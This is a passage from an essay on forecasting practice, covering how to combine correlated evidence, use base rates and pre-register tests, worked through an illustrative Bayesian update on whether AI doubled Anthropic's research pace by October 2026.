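Combining probabilities takes more care than combining quantities. Suppose five people start at 50% and each reaches 70% after seeing some evidence. If they all saw the same evidence, the combined probability is 70%. If each saw different, independent evidence, the odds multiply and the combined probability is almost 99%. If their evidence has a correlation of 0.6, it counts as about 1.5 independent pieces, which gives 78%. A plain average would be 70% in every case, which is too low when people have different evidence.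 Researchers in a large American forecasting tournament therefore pushed average forecasts further from 50%, which made them more accurate. The same adjustment would be a mistake for five newspapers that all relied on METR, because they would be repeating the same evidence.

The effect of starting from base rates is harder to isolate. In 2016 Welton Chang and colleagues reported that training of less than an hour made volunteers' geopolitical forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate. The training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, but it also covered other techniques. Base rates also mislead when a situation has few real precedents. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. But a trend is a kind of base rate, and in 2022 forecasts that assumed current trends would continue were hard to beat.

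The best evidence for choosing tests in advance comes from medicine. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American heart trials. Before 2000, when researchers didn't have to register their main outcome publicly in advance, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, only two of 25 did. Other things also changed over that period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. These trials were run by research teams with results to publish, but someone with a favourite theory about AI is similarly free to decide afterwards which evidence counts.

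Averaging has the most direct support of these practices, provided that the errors differ. The other two take little effort, and each makes up for something that ACH omits or leaves until the end.

### One update from start to finish

One example is the claim that by October 2026 AI had at least doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, compared with what it would have been without AI. The probabilities below are illustrative.

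In the summer, an outsider starts with estimates that predate Anthropic's August risk report. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that the speedup from AI in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. A survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in METR's *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. AI Futures reports that Daniel Kokotajlo estimates a gain of 2 times for coding.

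Engineering and coding are only part of research, and estimates of the productivity gain needed to double its overall pace ran from about 5 to 40 times. So she starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Kokotajlo's estimate already accounts for Anthropic's April staff survey, in which the average gain was 4 times, so she shouldn't count the survey again.

In August, Anthropic publicly reported a speedup of less than two. She thinks there was a 30% chance it would report this if the claim is true, since the company might be unsure or might prefer to report a figure below its own safety threshold. If the claim is false, she puts the chance at 60%. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, which lowers her probability to 5%.

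Next, she looks at released models, whose scores had risen faster since Mythos. She puts the chance of seeing this faster rise at 60% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, because a larger model could also explain it. Epoch AI had also traced an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, and warned that it might be limited to tasks whose answers are easy to check. The ratio of 1.5 raises her probability to 8%.

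Then METR reports that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. She thinks there was a 60% chance of such a report if the claim is true and a 12% chance if it is false. She doesn't go below 12% because METR's central estimates imply that AI alone made Anthropic only about 1.6 times as fast, so the report would also be unsurprising if the true speedup were just under two. The report is five times as likely if the claim is true, so her probability for the claim rises to 29%.

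This calculation treats the three pieces of evidence as independent, but METR had seen the material behind the other two. The index it analysed includes the scores of released models, and it had read a private version of Anthropic's August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the speedup just below two and described that figure as more likely too high than too low, but also called a true speedup above two "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

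She therefore starts again with METR's report and considers how much the other evidence adds once she knows what METR found.

| Evidence | Ratio if independent | Ratio after correction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's redacted report | 5 | 5 |
| Scores of released models | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic's public statement | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Combined ratio | 3.75 | 4.95 |
| Probability, starting from 10% | 29% | 35% |

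The correction raises her probability because the public statement was evidence against the claim, and it loses most of its weight once she knows about the private version. Correcting only the benchmark scores would have lowered the result to 23%. The formula for the effective number of sources would be a poor substitute here because it assumes all sources are equally informative. With a correlation of 0.6, it would treat METR's report and the benchmark scores together as weaker evidence than METR's report alone.

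Mistaking copies for new evidence would distort her estimate far more. If she read about METR's report in NDTV and multiplied her odds by 5 again, her estimate would rise from 35% to 73%. Doing the same with The Indian Express would raise it to 93%.

Her answer also depends heavily on numbers she can't know precisely:

| Change to the corrected calculation | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 35% |
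| METR's report has a ratio of 2 | 18% |
| METR's report has a ratio of 10 | 52% |
| Anthropic's statement keeps its ratio of 0.5 | 23% |
| Released models' scores keep their ratio of 1.5 | 43% |
| She starts at 5% | 21% |
| She starts at 25% | 62% |

"Somewhere between 20% and 60%" is therefore a more honest answer than 35%. She can give this answer and still be nearly certain that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, because the claim would be false even if AI had sped it up 1.6 times.

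When METR's report came out, Anthropic promised its own analysis within weeks, so she could decide beforehand how to respond. Suppose she thinks there is a 45% chance that the company will say AI has at least doubled its pace if that is true, and a 15% chance if it is false. If Anthropic says so, her confidence in the claim should rise from 35% to 62%. If it publishes an analysis that doesn't say so, her confidence should fall to 26%. She gives Anthropic about a 26% chance of saying so, and the average of her two possible new estimates, weighted by how likely each is, is still 35%. Planning to become more confident whatever Anthropic published would have been a mistake, because the average would then have been higher than 35%.
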